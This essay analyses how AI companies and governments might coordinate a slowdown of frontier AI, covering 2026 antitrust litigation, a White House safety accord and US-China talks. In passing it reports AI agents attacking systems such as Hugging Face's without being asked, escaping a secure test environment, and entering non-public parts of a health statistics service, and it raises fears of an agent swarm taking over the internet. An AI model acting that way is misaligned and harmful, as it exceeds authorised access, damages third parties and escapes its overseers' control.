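New members are easier to admit on standard terms than on individually negotiated ones. Nordhaus gives an example in which three regions gain 300 from an agreement and any two can decide how to divide it. If they begin with 100 each, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and any other division can be overturned in the same way. A single rule for everyone, such as the same limit on training runs, leaves less to renegotiate each time someone joins.

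Founders can also separate membership from the power to block changes. A country could join MIRI's coalition, accept inspections and receive chips without a seat on the council. This avoids giving each of 50 members a veto, but those without a seat could again complain that others wrote the rules. As a compromise, new members could vote on how the coalition shares benefits and chooses inspectors, while the council keeps control of the technical limits.

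## The leading US firms' 2026 attempt to slow down together

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have all said that AI could be a huge danger to humanity. In April, Grace (2026) asked what stops them from agreeing to pause, in *An easy coordination problem?*, a post on the blog of the research group AI Impacts. Grace accepted that an ordinary person would struggle to arrange a pause, but these four are rich and powerful, and one of them is a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. Grace thought that if they decided on a mutual pause, they could probably win over the other people they needed, including the leader of China, and work out how to police it. Grace doubted that the four were trying their hardest.

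Five months later, all four said publicly that AI development should slow down.

### Nine hours on a Saturday

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Amodei published on 12 September, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

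The essay proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would admit the embedded evaluators described earlier. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Under Amodei's proposal, companies could keep training models but would take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

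The essay appeared at 10 a.m. on the US East Coast (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk posted "Dario is right" about an hour later. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m. Altman also said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). By comparison, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter in 2023 asking every AI company to pause for six months, and no company did.

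The four had some groundwork to build on that morning. In July, senior employees at several of the companies had signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). On 15 September, OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). The nine hours are therefore much better evidence of how quickly the four could announce their support than of how quickly they could negotiate. Hassabis wrote that the details still needed working through, and Berkowitz wondered whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant.

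Amodei expected the second step to run into antitrust law. He wrote that the US government should mediate between the companies or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work.

### Four subscribers go to court

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They are asking for an injunction and for damages of three times what the subscribers lost (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

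They rely on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge agreements between competitors in two ways. They usually apply the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, which means they refuse to hear any justification. Agreements to limit output are a classic example. If a town's three bakeries agree to bake less bread, the price of bread will probably go up, and a court won't consider whether eating less bread would be good for the town. An agreement among AI companies to develop and release fewer models, or to release them later, looks much the same.

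The plaintiffs built their case almost entirely on what executives said in public. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, the replies as acceptance and Lehane's remarks as confirmation. They also present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent. Opponents of a slowdown may therefore be able to use a company's request for legal clearance as evidence that the slowdown was illegal.

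The obvious weakness in these allegations is that someone can agree the industry should slow down without promising to do so. Lehane's remarks show that the companies were in contact, but he described work on safety, which could mean many things other than limiting development. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers lost something, which is difficult if the companies carried on at the same speed. Their case would be much stronger if internal records showed an agreed timetable.

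The plaintiffs object to a private agreement among the companies to slow down together. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They do not claim that the companies' fears are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among these companies control its safety.

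Damages could be large but still affordable for the companies. Suppose 20 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a year's slowdown makes the services worth 5 per cent less to them. Each loses $1 a month, for a total of $240 million over the year, or $720 million after trebling. But Felstead points out that the companies' lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, further class actions and state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

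The legal risk makes an agreement less attractive even to companies that want one. In the opening example, two developers got 2 each if both slowed down and 0 each if both kept going. If an agreement brings a one-in-ten chance of a lawsuit that takes 30 from each of them, the expected loss is 3, and slowing down together is worth −1 to each. Both would then rather keep going than slow down together, which turns their prisoner's dilemma into a Deadlock game.

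### The parts that make a pause work are the parts that look illegal

Felstead applies the law to a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, under which a developer stops working on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers hear about the failure and stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have dealt with the danger and the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe several versions of the scheme, and the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit to it.

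| Version | Antitrust risk | How far a company can rely on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because they have no agreement | Hardly at all |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still holds back the others | Further, because the auditor deals with all of them |
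| The companies sign a pausing agreement with one another | High, and a court might find it illegal per se | Furthest, if the agreement includes checks and penalties |

A company that worries about its rivals will want a firm commitment, notice of any failed test, outside checks and penalties for leaving. But the same terms would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. Cartels face a similar problem, because the monitoring and compensation schemes described earlier helped them last but also left records.

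Arguing that the slowdown was for safety might not help, even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies, but no company can count on that.

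### Do the companies need an exemption?

Lawyers have proposed several ways around the problem. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could publish guidance on when they would judge safety cooperation under the rule of reason, as Felstead suggested in an earlier article for Lawfare. In February, the two agencies opened an inquiry into cooperation between competitors. Guidance would be fairly quick to write, but it wouldn't stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing.

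Congress could instead protect certain kinds of cooperation. In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would give AI developers antitrust protection for safety work. Felstead thinks the cleanest answer is a law requiring developers to stop at a given capability, because a company that stopped would then be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its rivals. Such a law is also the least likely answer in the near term. John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, said in September that passing anything soon would be challenging.

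Others think existing law already leaves enough room. Lehane compared the companies' safety work to that of airlines, which may share sensitive information to prevent accidents, and he doesn't expect to need a waiver. The Obama administration clarified that companies can exchange information about cyberattacks. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller of the law firm V&E argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests.

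Much of this disagreement disappears once we ask what the companies would be cooperating on. In a comment to the federal inquiry, the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, proposes asking whether cooperation is likely to harm consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. Airlines don't restrict output or suppress innovation when they share accident reports, and AI companies probably don't either when they share incident reports or use the same evaluators. A limit on the rate of progress does both by design. Altman and Lehane may therefore be right that OpenAI can start on evaluators and shared research now, while Amodei is right that the companies need the government's help to agree on a speed.

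They also disagree about how much the companies have asked for. Amodei wrote about a narrow waiver for conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for conversations would let the companies discuss how a slowdown might work, but it might not protect them if they carried one out.

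An American exemption wouldn't settle the matter in Europe either. Constantin notes that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that the only safe harbour it has created since then for standards agreed between competitors is for sustainability. The EU's top competition official has said competition between AI companies reduces the risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

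In November it was still unsettled whether a coordinated slowdown was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection, and on the 17th the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put that question to a group of contributors. By the end of the month, Amodei was outlining legislation that would include speed limits and, if Congress passed it, would avoid the need for a waiver.

### Self-interest or a real collective problem?

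Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the FTC, said on 15 September that he was "deeply suspicious" of the companies' requests. The companies wanted both new regulations, which could keep out competitors, and an exemption from antitrust law. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", after "moat", the business term for whatever protects a company from its rivals. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to it.

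Regulation can favour large companies even if nobody intends it to. If audits and safety staff cost $50 million a year, they would take 0.5 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI developer Cohere, accused the leading companies of trying to write the rules for everybody else and called them "a cartel by another name". A joint slowdown could also save the leaders money, because if all of them trained new models less often, each could still keep most of its customers.

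The companies' defenders can start with the plaintiffs' suggestion that each company slow down by itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, no company can risk doing this, because it would fall behind its rivals. The employees who signed the July statement described the same pressure from inside the companies. Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. A company in a prisoner's dilemma should say this, but it is also an easy promise to make when nobody expects the others to stop.

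Some of the companies' actions since then required real sacrifices. Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public this year because it had too much safety work to do. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) links to a report from 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents escaped from a secure test environment. Anthropic later delayed a training run. The critics also have interests of their own, since Cohere competes with the companies it accuses.

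Both accounts can be true, since the companies may face a real collective problem and still prefer a solution that suits them. It is therefore better to judge an agreement by its terms than by anybody's motives. A shared timetable for releasing models would be easy to misuse. An agreement would be harder to misuse if it started when a model failed a published test, ended when the developer fixed the problem, and treated new companies no worse than old ones. OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require audits only of the top AI developers. This answers part of Gomez's complaint, because small companies would not have to pay for audits.

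### What the companies signed

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

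The accord received its first deadlines on 3 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

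| Commitment | Who made it | Does it slow development? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators with access like an employee's | Anthropic, then OpenAI | No, though they could check a slowdown |
| Pacing the frontier | Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind | They supported the idea without settling the details |
| Safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December | Six companies | No |
| The training delay and 14-day wait described earlier | Anthropic alone | Yes |

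The companies acted together on evaluation and audits, but the only planned slowdown in the table came from one company. This is roughly what the law encourages, because a company that slows down alone hasn't made an agreement that anyone could challenge. It is also what we would expect from the earlier examples, because audits harm a company much less than falling behind does.

Even Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in his November essay, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Yet his five principles for legislation include pacing in general, and speed limits to keep AI from completely taking over its own development. He also reported that the embedded evaluators had begun work.

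### Four companies were enough for some things

Because there were so few companies, a handful of people could speak for most US frontier AI development. They could discuss safety for weeks before an announcement and respond to one another within hours, and the White House could later meet with the signatories together. This made it easier to agree on measures that each company could adopt without losing much. Anthropic was willing to admit evaluators even if no other company did, so k was 1 for that step.

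A slowdown needs more companies to take part. In the earlier six-actor example where restrained actors also lose ground to outsiders, k was 4. If four slow down and two don't, each of the four gains 2. If one of the four drops out, the other three lose 4 each. On those numbers, four companies are just enough, and any of them could end the agreement by leaving or demand concessions for staying.

Among the important companies outside the four, Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the idea (Parekh, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, 2026), but Meta and Nvidia rejected it (Gouin-Peyrot, *Freiner l'IA ?*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that companies should "run as fast as you can" (Slashdot, *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026). A slowdown could help Meta catch up and would probably reduce Nvidia's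 chip sales. Two weeks later, both companies signed the accord, which was broader than the original plan but, as Barrett would have predicted, required less, with audits instead of a slower pace.

Chinese developers were outside both arrangements, so the US companies' lead limits how much progress they can give up without falling behind, however gradually they slow down. Suppose US companies are six months ahead and cut their speed by half, while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The Chinese companies catch up after 12 months, by which time the US companies have given up six months of progress. If the US companies cut their speed by only a fifth, the Chinese companies take 30 months to catch up, but the US companies have still given up six months of progress by then.

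Amodei hoped that slowing down might give researchers an extra year or two to make AI safe. He later estimated that the American lead was rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so the US companies would have to use up all of it to gain even one year. They could gain more time if Chinese companies depend on copying American models, because the Chinese companies would then slow down too. They would have less time if the lead is closer to two months, which is how long Kimi K3.1 Pro took to match a public American model.

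The US government had more power to hold out than any of the companies. It could grant the waiver, support a law or leave the companies exposed to lawsuits, and it lost little by waiting. President Trump rejected calls for regulation, and his administration wants American companies to stay ahead of China's. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, instead dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that they had only wanted regulations that favoured them. But each company would have to slow down on its own, because agreeing to do it together would risk another lawsuit.

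Grace was right that four people could agree in public very quickly. But negotiators who consider only the frontier companies will overlook most of the people who could stop an enforceable slowdown. It would also need the consent of officials who distrust the four and the cooperation of companies that would profit by staying out, and it would have to survive lawsuits from subscribers.

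## The United States and China as a group of two

The American companies can slow down together only until Chinese ones catch up, so a longer pause would need China to join. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. By the end of November their governments had agreed to discuss AI risks and set up a channel for AI incidents, but had not agreed to slow down AI development.

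### What the two governments agreed

At the Beijing summit, the presidents agreed to start talks on AI, the first under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The talks began in New York on 20 September, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng. They met mainly to discuss trade, and China's commerce ministry described the session as a first AI dialogue within the existing trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)). Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

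Six days later, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026), which gives the official Chinese list of results, calls the dialogue an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits and puts the next exchange in November. The White House used almost the same words but called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House fact sheet did not say what would count as an incident.

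The two governments' accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ more. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The next day Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither guardrails nor military AI. In it, Xi calls on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and to keep AI under human control. This is compatible with the American accounts but commits China to less.

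| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Risks and benefits, including how to test models before release | Risks and benefits | The detailed agenda |
| Incident channel | Prompt warnings of serious incidents involving either side's models | A channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident, who staffs the channel, what happens after a warning |
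| Guardrails | "At least minimum guardrails" | Coordination against safety risks | What the minimum is |
| Military AI | A human involved in any major military operation | AI always under human control | Which decisions count, how anyone would check |

The gaps in the last column could matter in an emergency. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche, who compared the channel with Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. He warned that without shared criteria for warnings and responses, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. As of November 17, the governments had still not announced a separate date for that month's exchange.

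### Why an incident channel is easier than restraint

A government may want to report some incidents even if its rival never reports any. Suppose an American AI agent escapes and starts attacking Chinese computers. If Washington warns Beijing, it loses 2, because the warning is embarrassing and reveals something about the model. If it stays silent, there is a 10 per cent chance that Beijing thinks the attack is deliberate and retaliates, in which case Washington loses 30. The expected loss from silence is 3, which is more than 2, so Washington should send the warning whatever Beijing does, and k is 1 for this kind of incident.

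Other incidents are worth reporting only if the other government reports its own. Suppose Beijing would never suspect Washington, but a warning would benefit Beijing by 5 by helping it protect its own systems. Washington loses 2 by sending the warning and gains only if Beijing sends similar ones back. If each has one such incident a year and reports it, each gains 3 a year. A government that hides its incident gains 5 that year and nothing afterwards, assuming the other then stops reporting. Both should keep reporting if they value next year at least 0.4 times as much as this one.

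Restraint is harder to sustain when the two sides are competing for the lead. In that version of the opening example, each side got 2 a round if both slowed down, 8 if it alone kept going, and nothing if both kept going. The same calculation gives a minimum weight of 0.75 on the next round. If a side could cheat unnoticed for three rounds, the minimum would rise to 0.91, and if cheating gave it a decisive lead, the other side might not be able to retaliate at all.

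The reporting agreement has its own weakness, because nobody can punish a government for hiding an incident that nobody else discovers. The agreement will probably work best for incidents that cross borders, since the victim may notice them anyway.

The 2026 record fits these calculations. The two governments announced the channel six days after their first AI talks. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes a dialogue that includes exchanges on model testing and serious incidents, but no commitment to slow development. Bessent also wanted the two sides to exchange their best methods of testing models before release. That could be harder than sending warnings, because good tests can reveal what a government's own models can do. EconoTimes also cites Kyle Chan of Brookings, who suggests starting with technical information that isn't sensitive.

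The statement on military AI is a less obvious fit because it sounds like restraint, and a military that waits for a human decision could lose to one that doesn't. But each government might keep humans involved whatever the other did, since neither has much reason to want software to start a war on its behalf. The statement is also very loosely worded. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent referring to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". The second wording would permit many uses of autonomous weapons, and an inspector could hardly tell from outside whether a person or a program had made a decision.

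### Other explanations for the same record

Perhaps neither Trump nor Xi wanted restraint. *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026) reports that both had rebuffed calls from the US technology industry to slow down. On the morning of the Washington summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Justice Department (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). If both leaders prefer racing to mutual restraint, they are in a Deadlock game and have not yet reached the problem of enforcing a pause. Xi's calls for human control don't settle whether he wants restraint, because a government can want control over AI and still want to build it quickly.

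A government that wanted restraint on better terms might behave in the same way, as Fearon noted about the nuclear test-ban talks. The two governments seem to want different terms. Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that a fair relationship meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage" (Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)). Bessent said that American AI companies needed to keep their lead. Washington would prefer a freeze at today's capabilities, which would preserve that lead, while Beijing would prefer a limit that took effect only after China had caught up.

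Xi and Trump's relationship may have helped them agree. Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and Trump told him that "As long as you and I are in charge" there would never be a problem (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). But they made no breakthrough on chips, so their rapport doesn't explain why they agreed on some subjects and not others.

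Domestic politics explains more of the difference. Trump's party had just lost heavily in the midterm elections, including in farming states, and he could present crop sales or an agreement to keep talking as quick successes. Accepting limits on AI would have been awkward for him because he opposes strong regulation at home. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that the two sides might want to start with something relatively easy, such as agricultural trade, and build trust before moving on to AI and chips.

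The record also does not show that two governments agree faster than twenty would, since nobody held the same talks with twenty. The closest comparison is the Trump administration's decision to set up a dialogue with China while rejecting a larger role for international bodies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and the administration asked the G20 not to govern AI. This suggests that the administration is more comfortable with one partner than with many. But it also asked much less of China than global rules would have required of every country, so the substance of the commitments may have mattered more than the number of partners.

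### Chips and rare earths

Each country controls something the other needs. American companies design the best AI chips, and China dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers use in magnets, motors and electronics. China restricted rare-earth exports in 2025 in response to American tariffs. That November, the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls. Ten months later, American officials were complaining that deliveries still fell short, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). The two governments extended their trade truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027, and left rare earths and technology restrictions for later talks.

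Chinese companies can use advanced chips without importing them by renting computing power in foreign data centres. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department announced a new rule that restricts this remote access too, AsiaOne reports. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met in Shenzhen. Bessent said the next day that the United States had curtailed remote access.

Chip controls make refusing a deal to pause worse for China, but they also make racing more attractive to the United States. Suppose a pause is worth 12 to the two countries together, and each expects 4 from racing. Agreeing to pause then gains them 4 in total, and if they split that gain equally, each gets 6. Now suppose chip controls cut China's expected payoff from racing to 1 and leave the American payoff at 4. The gain from agreeing rises to 7, and an equal split of it gives the United States 7.5 and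 China 4.5. In this example, the controls make a deal more likely and improve the American terms.

But if the controls also raise the value the United States expects from racing, to 12, the two countries together expect 13 without a deal. The pause is worth only 12, so no division of it would satisfy both. The controls would then prevent an agreement even though they weaken China's position, because the United States would no longer want one.

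Bessent's comments after Shenzhen suggest that Washington values the controls mainly for the lead they give it over China. He called that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. The rule may also slow Chinese development, which is part of what Washington would want from a pause, without slowing American companies.

Export controls work as a bargaining tool only if China expects to get something by agreeing. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were one of Xi's top requests in September, but the AI talks that month did not cover export controls (Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Bessent said in November that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the best one China could buy under licence.

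The rare-earth dispute gives Washington a similar reason for doubt. If China promised to release more rare earths in return for chips, American officials would remember that they had announced almost the same Chinese promise in 2025. Each side could make its offer more believable by delivering in stages. For example, the United States could approve one shipment of chips for each quarter in which China's rare-earth deliveries met a target.

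The controls may also delay a deal by increasing distrust. In one version of the opening example, slowing down was worthwhile for a party only if it was at least about 86 per cent sure that the other would do the same. At that threshold, a new restriction that cut Beijing's confidence in Washington from 90 to 80 per cent would change its decision. Asia Times (2026) reports that, before the Washington summit, Chinese commentators predicted that the United States would tighten its controls and thought this would be counterproductive. Washington also distrusts Beijing. A memo by Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI (Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026)).

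The evidence so far is inconclusive. The chip rule didn't stop the Shenzhen meeting or the statements that followed, so cooperation that requires little of either government can apparently survive new restrictions. The rule is too recent to show how it affects cooperation that requires more. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and changes in Washington's politics to test relations further.

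The American advantage may shrink over time. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200 as China tries to build its own chips, though he thought its chipmakers were probably many years behind. Washington can wait if he is right, but if China catches up sooner, an offer of American chips will be worth less each year, which gives Beijing a reason to delay. Other countries can also develop their own supplies of rare earths, so neither side can count on keeping its leverage for long.

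Tying AI to trade gives the two sides more to exchange and lets them punish small breaches without ending an AI agreement. But it exposes the AI talks to unrelated disputes. The officials who run those talks also negotiate over soybeans, and the truce that keeps the wider talks calm runs out in January. It would be safer to keep the incident channel separate, because the two governments will need it most when they are getting on badly.

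### Are two governments enough?

The United States and China can open an incident channel on their own, but they depend on companies to tell them about incidents. In June, for instance, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Washington can't pass on a warning about an incident like this until the company reports it. A channel between Washington and Beijing also would not have warned Australia.

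Company leaders seem willing to report incidents. Sam Altman asked the UN Security Council in September for fast, shared incident reporting, and Dario Amodei proposed a global alert system. A duty to report would still be more reliable than goodwill, because companies would most like to hide their most embarrassing incidents.

A pause would require more of the companies, and the US government still has no law that clearly lets it limit training. If China stopped its developers and an American company refused to stop, China would have good reason to think the United States had cheated, even if the US government had tried to comply. Both countries should therefore have domestic laws to enforce a treaty before either has to stop.

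Other countries could undo a pause agreed by the United States and China, either by catching up or by renting out their computing power. American or Chinese developers could use foreign data centres to escape a domestic limit, as Chinese companies have done to get around chip controls, unless the host countries helped to enforce the limit.

Those countries may want something in return. In July, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China presents the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan would see a bilateral pause that kept chips from everyone else as that kind of denial.

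Some outsiders also have safety reasons to object. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the council that it used an open Chinese model instead. If the two powers agreed to restrict open models, they would need to give defenders another way to get help.

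Snidal found that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation most when only two states are involved. But adding a third government would change little as long as the United States and China mainly compare their gains with each other's. It therefore makes sense for the two to negotiate the first limits between themselves, provided they leave time to bring in the countries that host chips before others catch up.

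### Agreement first or a longer lead first?

Supporters of early talks point out that the United States can learn from the talks even if no pause results. Former American officials argued that AI safety talks would help Washington understand China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). China could learn about the United States in the same way, so each government has to decide whether it will learn more than it reveals. In addition, no lasting pause can work without China, whatever else the United States achieves first.

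People who want to secure the lead before negotiating think that talking too soon risks giving up an advantage for promises nobody can check. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Anthropic has argued that a large American lead would make productive safety talks more likely. A country that is far ahead can also pause for a while without losing first place.

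The argument for waiting depends on three conditions. American companies have to widen their lead, although some Chinese models have recently come within months of theirs. The lead must not grow so large that China has nothing to offer, since Stafford and Trager's model suggests that rivals bargain best when the gap is moderate. And Washington must still want a deal once it is further ahead, which the chip example gives some reason to doubt.

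Waiting also leaves more time for an accident. Suppose a year spent building the lead would improve the American terms by 3 units, and a serious accident during that year would do 50 units of harm to the United States. If an agreement would have prevented the accident, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of an accident is below 6 per cent. That threshold is higher if an agreement would prevent few accidents, and much lower if an accident would be far more harmful.

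This disagreement is mostly about restraint. Bessent supports both the incident channel and a larger lead, and the channel doesn't interfere with the lead. The choice will be harder for measures that delay a developer by a few weeks. In Caixin, a Chinese business publication, Abiri (2026) proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A duty to test models before release would be a modest restraint, and cheating on it would be easier to notice than secret training because releases are public. The other government would still need to see some of the test results to know that the company hadn't skipped the difficult tests.
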